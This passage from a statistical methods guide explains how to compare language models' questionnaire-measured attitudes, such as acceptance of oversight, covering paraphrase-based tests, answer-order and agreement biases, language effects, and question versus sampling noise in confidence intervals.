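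### A test that holds across paraphrases

Ordinary significance tests can be badly misleading when many answers come from the same wording of the question. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, pointed out that such a test may show a difference between the answers to two prompts that mean the same thing. They proposed comparing a difference with the variation in answers across equivalent prompts.

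Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, developed a simpler test that treats each wording, not each answer, as one piece of evidence. They designed it for market research, in which a language model plays many shoppers who react to two messages. Adapted to two models that answer the same questionnaire, it works as follows:

1. Write several wordings of the whole questionnaire, and give each one to both models with the same number of runs.
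2. For each wording, average model A's answers over all questions and runs, do the same for model B, and subtract. This gives one gap per wording.
3. Average these gaps to get the overall gap.
4. Assume that the models do not differ, so that each gap could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Go through every possible combination of plus and minus signs, and recalculate the overall gap for each.
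5. Count the combinations whose overall gap is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Their share of all combinations is the P value.

Suppose six wordings give gaps between A and B of 0.42, 0.18, 0.35, 0.07, 0.51 and 0.27, which average 0.30. Six gaps have 64 possible combinations of signs. Only two of them, all plus and all minus, give an average at least 0.30 from zero, so the P value is 2/64, or 0.03. If the fourth gap had been −0.07, four combinations would have given an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, and the P value would have been 0.06.

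With five wordings there are 32 combinations, so the P value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. The test therefore needs at least six wordings to give a significant result at the usual 5% level. When there are too many combinations to list, a computer can draw a large random sample of them.

To check for false alarms, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a request to buy sneakers into two groups and compared them. The groups were designed not to differ, so any significant difference was a false alarm. With 50 simulated shoppers, a standard sign test found a significant difference more than half the time for most of the ten models. The new test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The sign test failed because it treats every shopper as independent evidence, but a phrasing that made one shopper more likely to buy tended to have the same effect on the others. Answers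 to questions that share an instruction can be correlated in the same way.

Helm and Priebe also found that adding wordings helped more than adding runs. For one Mistral model with 14 billion parameters and 50 shoppers, the test detected a real difference in preference 49% of the time with five wordings and 20 runs of each. It did so every time with 20 wordings and five runs of each, which takes the same number of answers. Some of this difference comes from the test itself. With only five wordings, significant results were possible only because they sampled the sign combinations at random instead of listing them all. But adding wordings also helped more than adding runs in their simulations, which covered a range of total numbers of answers.

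The test has been tried only on yes-or-no answers from models playing shoppers, but the calculation works equally well for averages on a five-point scale. A significant result would show that the gap between A and B holds across wordings of these 20 questions, not that it would appear with 20 new ones.

### Writing fair paraphrases

All of these methods depend on wordings that have the same meaning. In a fair set of paraphrases, each one keeps the question's content and answer format, and researchers complete the set before anyone sees the results.

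Swapping synonyms does not always preserve a question's content. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested political questions using the terms that opposing sides prefer for the same issue. Across ten models, switching from one side's term to the other's moved the average stance by more than 0.9 points in multiple-choice answers and by nearly 0.6 in free text. Such terms imply an argument, so a study that mixes them measures framing effects as well as wording noise. Negating a statement also changes its content, because agreement then expresses the opposite opinion.

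Paraphrases written by a language model need checking for the same reason. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), one scenario asks whether a daughter's athletic opportunity or her "social/moral standing" is non-negotiable. One machine-written version refers to her reputation and another to her integrity. Someone can lose their reputation and keep their integrity, so the two versions pose different dilemmas. Moore and colleagues checked their paraphrases in two ways that a small study can easily copy. They read all the English ones by hand, and removed three of 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had changed. For the other languages, they asked people who spoke them whether each set of phrasings was "asking the same thing".

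No check can prove that two wordings are equivalent. Schwager and colleagues argue that perfect equivalence would be unhelpful anyway, because versions that a model could not tell apart could not be used to measure wording noise. They propose using wordings that researchers might realistically have chosen. Even trivial differences can meet this standard. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a *z*.

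The answer format should stay fixed because the number, labels and order of the options also affect the answers. A researcher who rewrites the question and the options together can't tell which change affected the answer. But the instruction should vary along with the questions, because it strongly affected the answers in several of these studies.

Writing the paraphrases in advance prevents researchers from keeping the versions that produce the gap they hoped for. Researchers can also be tempted to choose a wording for honest reasons. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B tended to refuse the survey's own question, "How important is God in your life?". Their version was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals returned.

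Translating a question into another language and back by machine, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, gives researchers less choice over the wording. The results still need checking, since nine of their English statements came back unchanged. Whatever the method, researchers should give both models every wording and publish the gap between the models for each one, including wordings where the gap shrank or reversed.

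## Answer format, question order and language

Averaging over paraphrases brings a score closer to the attitude researchers want to measure, but changing the answer format, question order or language can alter what a study measures. A model that has to pick a number may express an opinion it would never give in free text. It may answer a question about audits differently after ten questions about AI disasters. A Spanish translation may carry associations that the English lacks, and it also tests how the model treats a different group of users.

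Researchers should balance the order of the options by using each arrangement equally often, so that the score doesn't depend on which option comes first. But they should report results separately for each language and answer format, because a difference between English and Spanish answers, or between a ticked box and a free reply, may itself be a finding that an average would hide.

### The order of the answer options

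A model can favour an answer option because of its position in the list or its label, regardless of its content. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, a project summary from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes this in 43 models that answered questions from a US government survey. For example, the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A".

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions about values without assigning them a persona. They asked each question 25 times with the options in their usual order and 25 times with the order reversed. All nine models chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 5% for Llama-3.2-1B and 118% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama-3.1-8B chose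 the option more than 20 times as often when it came last.

The larger models still looked steadier on another measure, the share of questions on which reversing the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same. That share was 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for Llama-3.3-70B, but between 0% and 10% for the three smaller Llama models. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Mistral 7B reached 68%. Sampling noise also lowers the share, because a model that varies from run to run will rarely produce the same distribution twice. This probably explains why Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% even though it had the weakest preference for the last position.

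Most newer models seem less sensitive to order. In the initial screening for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), listing an answer first raised its share by about 2 percentage points, and 83% of model–question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, which covered both orders. GPT-5 mini was an exception. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, but the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in a yes/no format. A correction estimated in one format may therefore increase the error in another.

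If the order of the answer options affects two models differently, it changes the gap between them. Suppose model A averages 3.80 when "strongly agree" comes last and 3.40 when it comes first, while model B averages 3.50 either way. The gap is 0.30 when "strongly agree" comes last, but 0.10 when averaged over both orders.

Asking more questions does not correct for a model's preference for one position if the option that raises the score is usually in the same place. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options in a fixed order. An automated check could identify the option that counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that tended to choose the second option regardless of content would therefore score higher. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but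 its records do not include the number of scenarios or the size of the effects.

Balancing the order does not require extra runs. A researcher who planned six runs per question can use three in each order, convert all the answers to the same scale and average them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adopted this half-and-half design after finding that reversing the scale moved a small model's normalised averages by about 0.20, though that model was imitating survey respondents.

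Researchers who reverse the answer options also have to decide whether the numbers move with them. Rupprecht and colleagues moved each number with its option, which tests the effect of position. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) kept the numbers in place and reversed only the labels. That design also balances out a preference for a particular number, such as 4.

### A tendency to agree

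A tendency to choose "agree" persists wherever that option appears, so reversing the order of the options does not correct it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for this and similar biases in 56 models with a 300-question personality test. The test measures each trait with statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with the other, and the correlation between average agreement with each kind ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Among the models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Five models gave the same number to every statement.

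Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a bias towards one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. These shares depend on both the strength of the bias and how much the models' personalities differ. If training has made all chat models similarly agreeable and calm, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variation. The bias should account for a smaller share on topics where models disagree.

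The 46 open models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the bias was only slightly weaker in the larger ones. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones and matched the typical person on two of the five traits.

Researchers can correct for a model's tendency to agree by including statements for which agreement expresses the opposite attitude. Suppose the 20 statements given to A and B all favour oversight, and the researchers add 20 that oppose it. A averages 3.80 on the first set and 2.80 on the second, while B averages 3.50 and 2.50. Adding half the difference between a model's two averages to the midpoint of 3 estimates its attitude without this bias. The estimate for A is 3 + (3.80 − 2.80)/2 = 3.50, and B's is the same. The gap of 0.30 on the first set therefore came entirely from A's stronger tendency to agree.

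### Forced choices and free answers

A model asked for a single number can't answer "it depends". If it can write freely, it may set out both sides or decline to answer, and researchers then have to decide how to score the reply. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither option. They also cite a 2026 comparison of openly available models in which the values a model ranked highly in a questionnaire bore almost no relation to those in its free-text replies (median correlation 0.04).

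Moore and colleagues, however, found relatively consistent answers across multiple-choice and open formats. Weeber, Ceron and Padó, in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained versions of two small models towards the left or the right and had them write short opinion pieces, which an AI judge rated. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-trained versions the least, as their multiple-choice answers would suggest, but almost all the versions still leaned left in free text. The versions were deliberately trained to differ widely, so the result does not show that a small gap would survive a change of format.

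The number of options in a fixed-choice question also affects models' answers. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report that 67% of models chose the middle of the scale significantly more often when it had five points, and 89% did so when it had 11. A midpoint lets models avoid taking sides, and two models may use it to different degrees.

Reading a model's probabilities for each option can be misleading too, because the most probable first token often does not match the answer the model gives when it writes freely (*Survey Response Generation*, 2025). The probabilities may also contain little information. In a pilot with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) found that almost all the probability fell on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs. Changing which label stood for which answer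 altered some of the results.

Fixed-option answers are much easier to collect and score than free answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used fixed options because it needed more than 260 million responses from models playing characters. A small comparison needs far fewer, so it can ask at least some of its questions both ways. If A leads B by 0.30 on the scale but the judge finds no difference in their free answers, the researchers should report both results rather than an average of 0.15, which would describe neither.

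### One conversation or separate calls

People's answers depend on what they have just been asked. Kang recounts a 1997 Gallup poll in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's and half did the reverse. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest, compared with 57% of those asked about him after Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap was 18 points when each came first, but only 3 points when each came second.

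A language model calculates each answer from text that includes the earlier questions and answers. Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers shifted when personality questions were asked together, which they attribute to the models inferring that someone was evaluating them. In a pilot with only one model, Kang also found answers that flipped completely when two questions swapped places.

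Kreutner and colleagues gave ten models the same 16 questions in three ways: in separate prompts, one after another in a single conversation, and all together in one prompt. The models imitated 7,530 survey respondents and rated their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100, so the study is only indirect evidence about the models' own attitudes. The researchers measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, this distance was 14.7 points with separate prompts and 13.6 with all the questions in one prompt. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 27.5 to 18.2. Not every small model improved when it saw the questions together, and Gemma 3 4B did best with separate prompts.

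Kreutner and colleagues recommend asking all the questions in a single prompt for simulations with long character descriptions, partly because it took less than half as long to run. For studies of a model's own attitudes, separate calls are the better default because no question can then affect the answer to another. Researchers studying a model's answers in the middle of a conversation should rotate the order of the questions, give both models the same orders and treat each conversation as one repetition.

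### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. They sent each of the 62 statements in a separate call, four times per language, at a temperature of 0.5. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. The table shows the average economic positions, where a lower number is further left.

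| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Five models form ten pairs. On the economic axis, four pairs changed order between English and Spanish, and four did between English and French. On the social axis, four changed order in Spanish and five in French. All four economic reversals in Spanish involved Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish.

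Some reversals mean little because the models' scores were so close. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 units apart on the English social axis. The variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.21 for that gap, so the two could easily swap places if the researchers repeated the test in English. Mistral Large's economic position in English is clearer, because it was 0.78 units to the right of the next model, about four times the standard error from sampling noise.

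Sampling noise was generally modest. The standard deviation of a model's position between runs was 0.4 units or less in 24 of the 30 combinations of model, language and axis, and never exceeded 0.87. The largest standard deviation for a shift between languages was 1.09, while GPT-3.5 moved 4.78 units to the right between English and French.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested whether the shifts depended on a few statements, by recalculating them many times from random selections of the questionnaire's statements. For 13 of the 30 shifts between pairs of languages, the resulting 90% interval excluded zero. But five statements accounted for 57% of the total movement on the economic axis between English and Spanish.

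A poor official translation could produce such shifts, so the researchers used machine translation to make new Spanish and French versions of the English questionnaire. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Three of the four economic reversals in Spanish still appeared with the new translation, and all three involved Mistral Large.

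Rewording the questionnaire within each language changed the results more. GPT-3.5's economic shift from English to Spanish fell from +2.125 to −0.031, and the other four models all showed a robust shift to the left, which only Mistral Large had done before. One reason is that the shift is measured relative to the English answers, and rewording the English statements had moved four of the five models to the right. That alone makes the Spanish answers look further left. GPT-3.5's shift between English and French held up better, at +2.59 after rewording.

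The researchers then tried a different political test, from the website IDRlabs. Language still affected the scores, but differently. GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 moved to the left. The evidence that language affects scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shift.

### Why other studies found smaller differences

Weeber and colleagues reached a different conclusion using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They found no significant overall difference between English and the other languages. Differences on single issues were rare, though answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English. When they trained two models on English political texts, the models' opinions shifted in all five languages, which suggests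 that much of what determines a model's answer is shared across languages.

The study's design made stable results more likely. Weeber and colleagues began with 15 models and kept only the six that passed at least half of their stability tests. They averaged over 72 wordings of each statement, including paraphrases, negations, opposites and both orders of the answer options, and ran each wording 30 times at a temperature of 1.0. The averaging removes much of the wording noise and the tendency to agree, either of which can look like an effect of language when a study uses one version per language. They also recorded only agreement or disagreement, so a move from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" would not have registered.

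Weeber and colleagues' main analysis also looked for language effects that generalise across models. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 moved to the right in Spanish and Mistral Large moved to the left. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel in an overall estimate. Weeber and colleagues did find some significant effects within single models, and they did not count ranking reversals. Both studies tested GPT-3.5. Its Spanish shift disappeared after one rewording, which fits the idea that averaging over wordings matters, but its French shift remained. Differences in statements and scoring probably also explain part of the disagreement.

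Whether a change of language alters a ranking also depends on how far apart the models are. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 of their models the same scenarios in English and Russian. The share of choices that counted towards the score changed by only about 3 percentage points on average, while the full set of 20 models ranged from 55% to 84%. The rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other. For the five models on the Political Compass, the average economic shift between English and Spanish was 0.80 units, larger than the average distance of 0.575 between two models in English. Shifts of that size can easily change a ranking unless all the models shift in the same direction by similar amounts.

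In these studies, the broad direction of models' attitudes was more stable than their ranking. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found all 15 positions on the economic left and 14 on the libertarian side of the social axis. The six models that Weeber and colleagues kept also leaned left overall. When Didenko and colleagues changed the model's role, for example from adviser to agent, the top and bottom of their ranking stayed fairly stable, but models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places. A finding that models A and B both accept oversight is therefore more likely to hold in another language than a finding that A accepts it more than B does. To support the second kind of finding, researchers need to report the gap between the two models separately for each language.

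## The number of questions

Model A's lead of 0.30 over model B depends on which questions researchers ask about oversight, as well as on the questionnaire's wording and language. Researchers can estimate this question noise from how much the gap varies among their existing questions, without writing another 20.

### Question noise and sampling noise

An answer can differ from a model's average attitude for two reasons. The model may agree with this statement more or less than with most others on the theme, and this run may come out higher or lower than the model's usual answer to it. A single score is therefore a sum of three parts:

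score = average over the theme + deviation of the question + deviation of the run

Averaging *R* runs divides the sampling variance by *R* but leaves the question deviation untouched, because all runs of a question share it. Averaging over *n* independently chosen questions then divides both variances by *n*:

variance of a model's average = (question variance + sampling variance ÷ *R*) ÷ *n*

The variance from questions and the variance from runs add because the run deviations average zero on every question, regardless of that question's own deviation. More runs reduce only the variance from runs, while more questions reduce both.

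Suppose each model's question variance is 0.75 and its sampling variance is 0.25 per answer. With 20 questions and one run of each, the standard error of A's average is √(1.00/20), or 0.22. Five runs of each question reduce it to 0.20, and further runs could not bring it below 0.19. With 40 questions and five runs of each, it would be 0.14.

### Comparing the models question by question

A and B answered the same 20 questions, which allows a more precise comparison. A statement that both models readily endorse raises both averages, and this shared effect cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. In a paired comparison, they calculate the difference *d* between A's and B's average answers to each question, and then treat the 20 differences as the data:

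paired standard error = √[sum of (*d* − mean *d*)² ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))]

If the two models' answers were unrelated, the question variance of the difference would be 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. Suppose it is 0.64 because the models tend to agree with the same statements (a correlation of 0.57). Each model's sampling noise adds 0.25/5 = 0.05, so the total variance is 0.74. The table compares the paired standard error with three others that researchers might calculate from the same data.

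| Treatment of the data | Calculation | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20 questions, only the runs vary | √(2 × 0.25/100) | 0.07 |
| 100 independent answers per model | √(2 × 1.00/100) | 0.14 |
| 20 question averages per model, unpaired | √(2 × 0.80/20) | 0.28 |
| 20 paired differences | √(0.74/20) | 0.19 |

The first result is correct for a claim about these 20 questions, and the last is correct for a claim about the theme. The third would be correct if each model had answered its own set of 20 questions. Treating all 100 answers as independent is wrong in all three cases. Here it puts the gap 2.1 standard errors from zero, with a P value of 0.03, which would mislead the researchers into reporting a significant difference.

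The paired standard error is close to the 0.20 assumed at the start. The researchers estimate the spread of the differences from only 20 values, so they should replace the usual factor of 1.96 with 2.09, from the *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of questions). The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.10 to 0.70, so the study doesn't show that A accepts oversight more than B.

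Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how treating every answer as independent distorts the width of intervals. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. The resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about these 99 problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

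### What extra runs and extra questions buy

With the variances in the example, the paired standard error changes as follows:

| Questions | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error, but quadrupling the number of runs from five to 20 barely changes it. With the same 100 answers per model, the researchers could have reduced the standard error to 0.11 by asking 100 questions once each.

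New questions cost more than new runs, though, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when both have a price. Applied to the paired comparison, it is

best *R* = √[(sampling variance ÷ question variance) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a run)]

Here the sampling variance, summed over both models, is 0.50, and the question variance is 0.64. Five runs per question are best if a new question costs as much as about 32 runs of both models. The exact number of runs matters little. In Zhou and colleagues' data, using five runs instead of the 16 given by the formula widened the intervals by only 1.3%. But a study needs at least two runs per question, because researchers can't separate sampling noise from question noise with only one.

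Studies disagree about how much the extra runs help. Zhou and colleagues found that, compared with one run, unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% at most. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs for averaging to remove.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of coding, mathematics and other skills, and found much larger gains. For example, when two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one run has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 4 points. Doing both reduces it to 1 or 2, which lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

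In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model were trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

Pairing explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues' 14% applies to a single model's score, which includes the full question variance. Subtracting two models' scores on the same questions removes the question variance they share, so sampling noise makes up more of the remaining variance. In the oversight example, going from one run to unlimited runs would narrow an unpaired interval by 13% and a paired interval by 25%. Temperature also affects how much of the noise comes from sampling. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for most of their models. On one coding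 test, Wang found that question noise dominated at 0.2 and sampling noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### Do these gains apply to attitudes?

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply elsewhere. Pairing works well on such tests because some problems are hard for almost every model. Opinion statements have no such difficulty, so pairing helps only to the extent that two models agree with the same statements. If A's and B's answers were uncorrelated, the paired standard error would be 0.28, the same as the unpaired one. If A favoured shutdown and opposed audits while B did the reverse, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one. The paired formula is still the better choice, because the unpaired one would understate the noise in that case.

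Results from the Political Compass also suggest that averaging over runs helps less with attitudes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared each model's answers between languages question by question, much as in the paired comparison. For each model's shift between languages, they reported a 95% interval from resampling the statements and the standard deviation across four runs.

Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error that includes both kinds of noise. Dividing the standard deviation by two gives the standard error of a four-run average from sampling noise alone. The standard error that includes both kinds of noise was larger for all 30 shifts, and the median ratio was about 3.6. At that ratio, sampling noise accounts for 8% of the variance, and unlimited further runs would narrow the interval by about 4%.

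This comparison is rough because four runs give an imprecise standard deviation. It also covers one model in two languages instead of two models in one language. But one model's answers in two languages should have more in common than two different models' answers, and question noise was still larger than sampling noise. The temperature was 0.5, and a higher one would probably have increased the share of sampling noise.

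Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only published scores. With one run per question, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. The rule fits the oversight example fairly well (0.24 against 0.22), but only because the example assumes that the models agree with many of the same statements. For a real questionnaire, researchers have to check the correlation between the models' answers.

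### Why paraphrases and runs are not new questions

Suppose the researchers had written a single question about shutdown in six wordings and asked each wording five times. They would have 30 answers from each model but no information about whether A's lead extends to audits. The extra wordings and repeats only improve the estimate for that one question.

*Clusters* are groups of answers that tend to resemble one another, such as runs of the same question, paraphrases, or questions on the same topic. A standard formula from survey research, the *design effect*, shows how much clustering increases the variance of an average:

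design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. *ρ* is 0 if clustering makes no difference and 1 if every answer in a cluster is the same. In the oversight example, three quarters of a single answer's variance comes from the question, so *ρ* is 0.75 for repeated runs. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so 100 answers are as informative as single answers to 25 different questions.

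*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, notes that treating a model's repeated answers like answers from different people makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan their sample size around the number of independent units. If the conclusion concerns only models A and B, the independent units are the questions.

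For a paired comparison with clusters, Miller recommends the following standard error:

1. Subtract the average gap from the gap on each question.
2. Add up the results within each cluster, and square each total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

If four questions about shutdown each have a gap 0.5 above the average, their deviations add up to 2, and the square of that sum is 4. Squaring each deviation before adding would give 4 × 0.25 = 1. The formula therefore gives a larger standard error when gaps in the same cluster deviate in the same direction, and a smaller one when they offset each other.

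Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests, using models made by Anthropic. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which made the test only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only about 10%, so the number of questions per passage is not enough to predict the effect. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in different languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so counting translations of a questionnaire as new questions can make results look more precise than they are.

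Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a more controlled test with a small mathematics model. The problems came from templates that can each produce many variants of one school problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases, and in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

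The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. If six paraphrases of an opinion question were as strongly correlated, they would provide as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.74), or about 1.3, independent questions. The actual correlation between paraphrases could be higher or lower. In Qiu's second test, which drew software tasks from 12 projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04.

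Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu also calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole clusters, a similar method. These contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with 40 software tasks from two projects, and never with one project, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Qiu's solution is to estimate *ρ* from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 clusters, then multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This worked well for scores based on single attempts. But *ρ* depends on both the models and the questions, so researchers can't apply a value from a mathematics test to opinions about oversight.

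### Confidence intervals with few questions

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Miller considers this interval adequate for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that it fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

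They simulated tests on which the true result was known. For each of 100 possible success rates, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. They ran similar simulations for clustered questions, for two models answering separate questions and for paired comparisons.

Even with 100 unrelated questions and one model, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The share was lower for smaller tests and for small paired comparisons. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the test questions many times, were also too narrow. Clustered standard errors did not fix the problem on small tests.

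If a model agrees with all 20 statements in a yes/no questionnaire, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. Likewise, if A and B give the same answer to every question, the paired standard error is zero, as if the study had proved that they never differ. This can easily happen in a study of attitudes because models often answer opinion questions the same way every time.

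Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single model. One is the Wilson interval, a formula designed for percentages, which gives 84% to 100% for the model that agreed 20 times out of 20. The other is a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely at first and then updating with the data. For the same model, it also runs from 84% to almost 100%.

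To compare two models, they recommend Bayesian intervals, preferably a paired version that allows for correlation between the models' answers. This method can also give the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's, which a conventional confidence interval can't. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that took the clusters into account was accurate at every sample size they tested.

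Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew most of the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals and often did better.

The simulations used zeros and ones, so they don't directly apply to the 20 differences between A and B, which come from averaged answers on a five-point scale. These averages can take many more values, so the normal distribution should usually fit them better. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09 corrects for having estimated the spread from only 20 questions, but not for a lopsided set of differences. If A scored 3 points higher on one question, that question alone would account for half of A's 0.30 lead. Researchers should look at the 20 differences individually before relying on the interval.

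### Does a fixed questionnaire have question noise?

The formulas for question noise treat the questions as a random sample from a larger collection. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reject this assumption for the Political Compass because its statements are always the same. If they are right, a claim that one model is to the left of another on the Political Compass doesn't have to allow for how the models would answer other questions. Wang accepts the same reasoning for a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those exact questions.

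Researchers also rarely choose questions at random. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website and acknowledge that calling them a sample is an idealisation. Questionnaire writers usually try to cover a theme evenly, which can make the average score more dependable than the formula implies. But they may also pick statements on which they expect models to differ, which biases the result in a way that the standard error does not measure.

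The case for including question noise goes back to a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment. Two researchers each pick some words at random and test whether people perform a task better with nouns or with verbs, when there is no real difference. One finds a significant advantage for nouns and the other for verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. Rerunning A and B on the same 20 questions is like recruiting new participants for the same words.

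Ball and colleagues found that the choice of words in a question matters even for simple tasks. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in lists of 20. It was right 48% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach", but 30% of the time with "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure came from 500 trials, so its margin of sampling error was about 4 points. A researcher who tested only the fruit lists would have had a precise estimate but no reason to suspect that it depended on the choice of words.

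Whether to include question noise therefore depends on whether the claim is about these 20 questions or the attitude behind them. The standard error of A's lead is 0.07 for the questions and 0.19 for the attitude. Most readers care about the attitude, since few will ever put those exact questions to a model. The larger standard error is approximate because it relies on the idealised assumption that the questions were sampled at random, but leaving question noise out would mean assuming that it is zero.

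Researchers can also treat the topics as fixed and the questions within each topic as a sample. Suppose the 20 questions cover five topics with four questions each, and half of the question variance in the difference (0.32 of 0.64) lies between topics. If the claim is about exactly these five topics in equal proportion, the variation between them no longer counts as noise, and the standard error falls from 0.19 to √(0.42/20), or 0.14. If the five topics are a sample of all the topics that could come under oversight, they are clusters, and the standard error rises to √(0.32/5 + 0.42/20), or 0.29.

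Qiu's results on a mathematics test show the same contrast. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from one draw to the next, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. Researchers can gain this precision in a questionnaire by deciding which topics define oversight, and how much weight each should have, before they write the questions.

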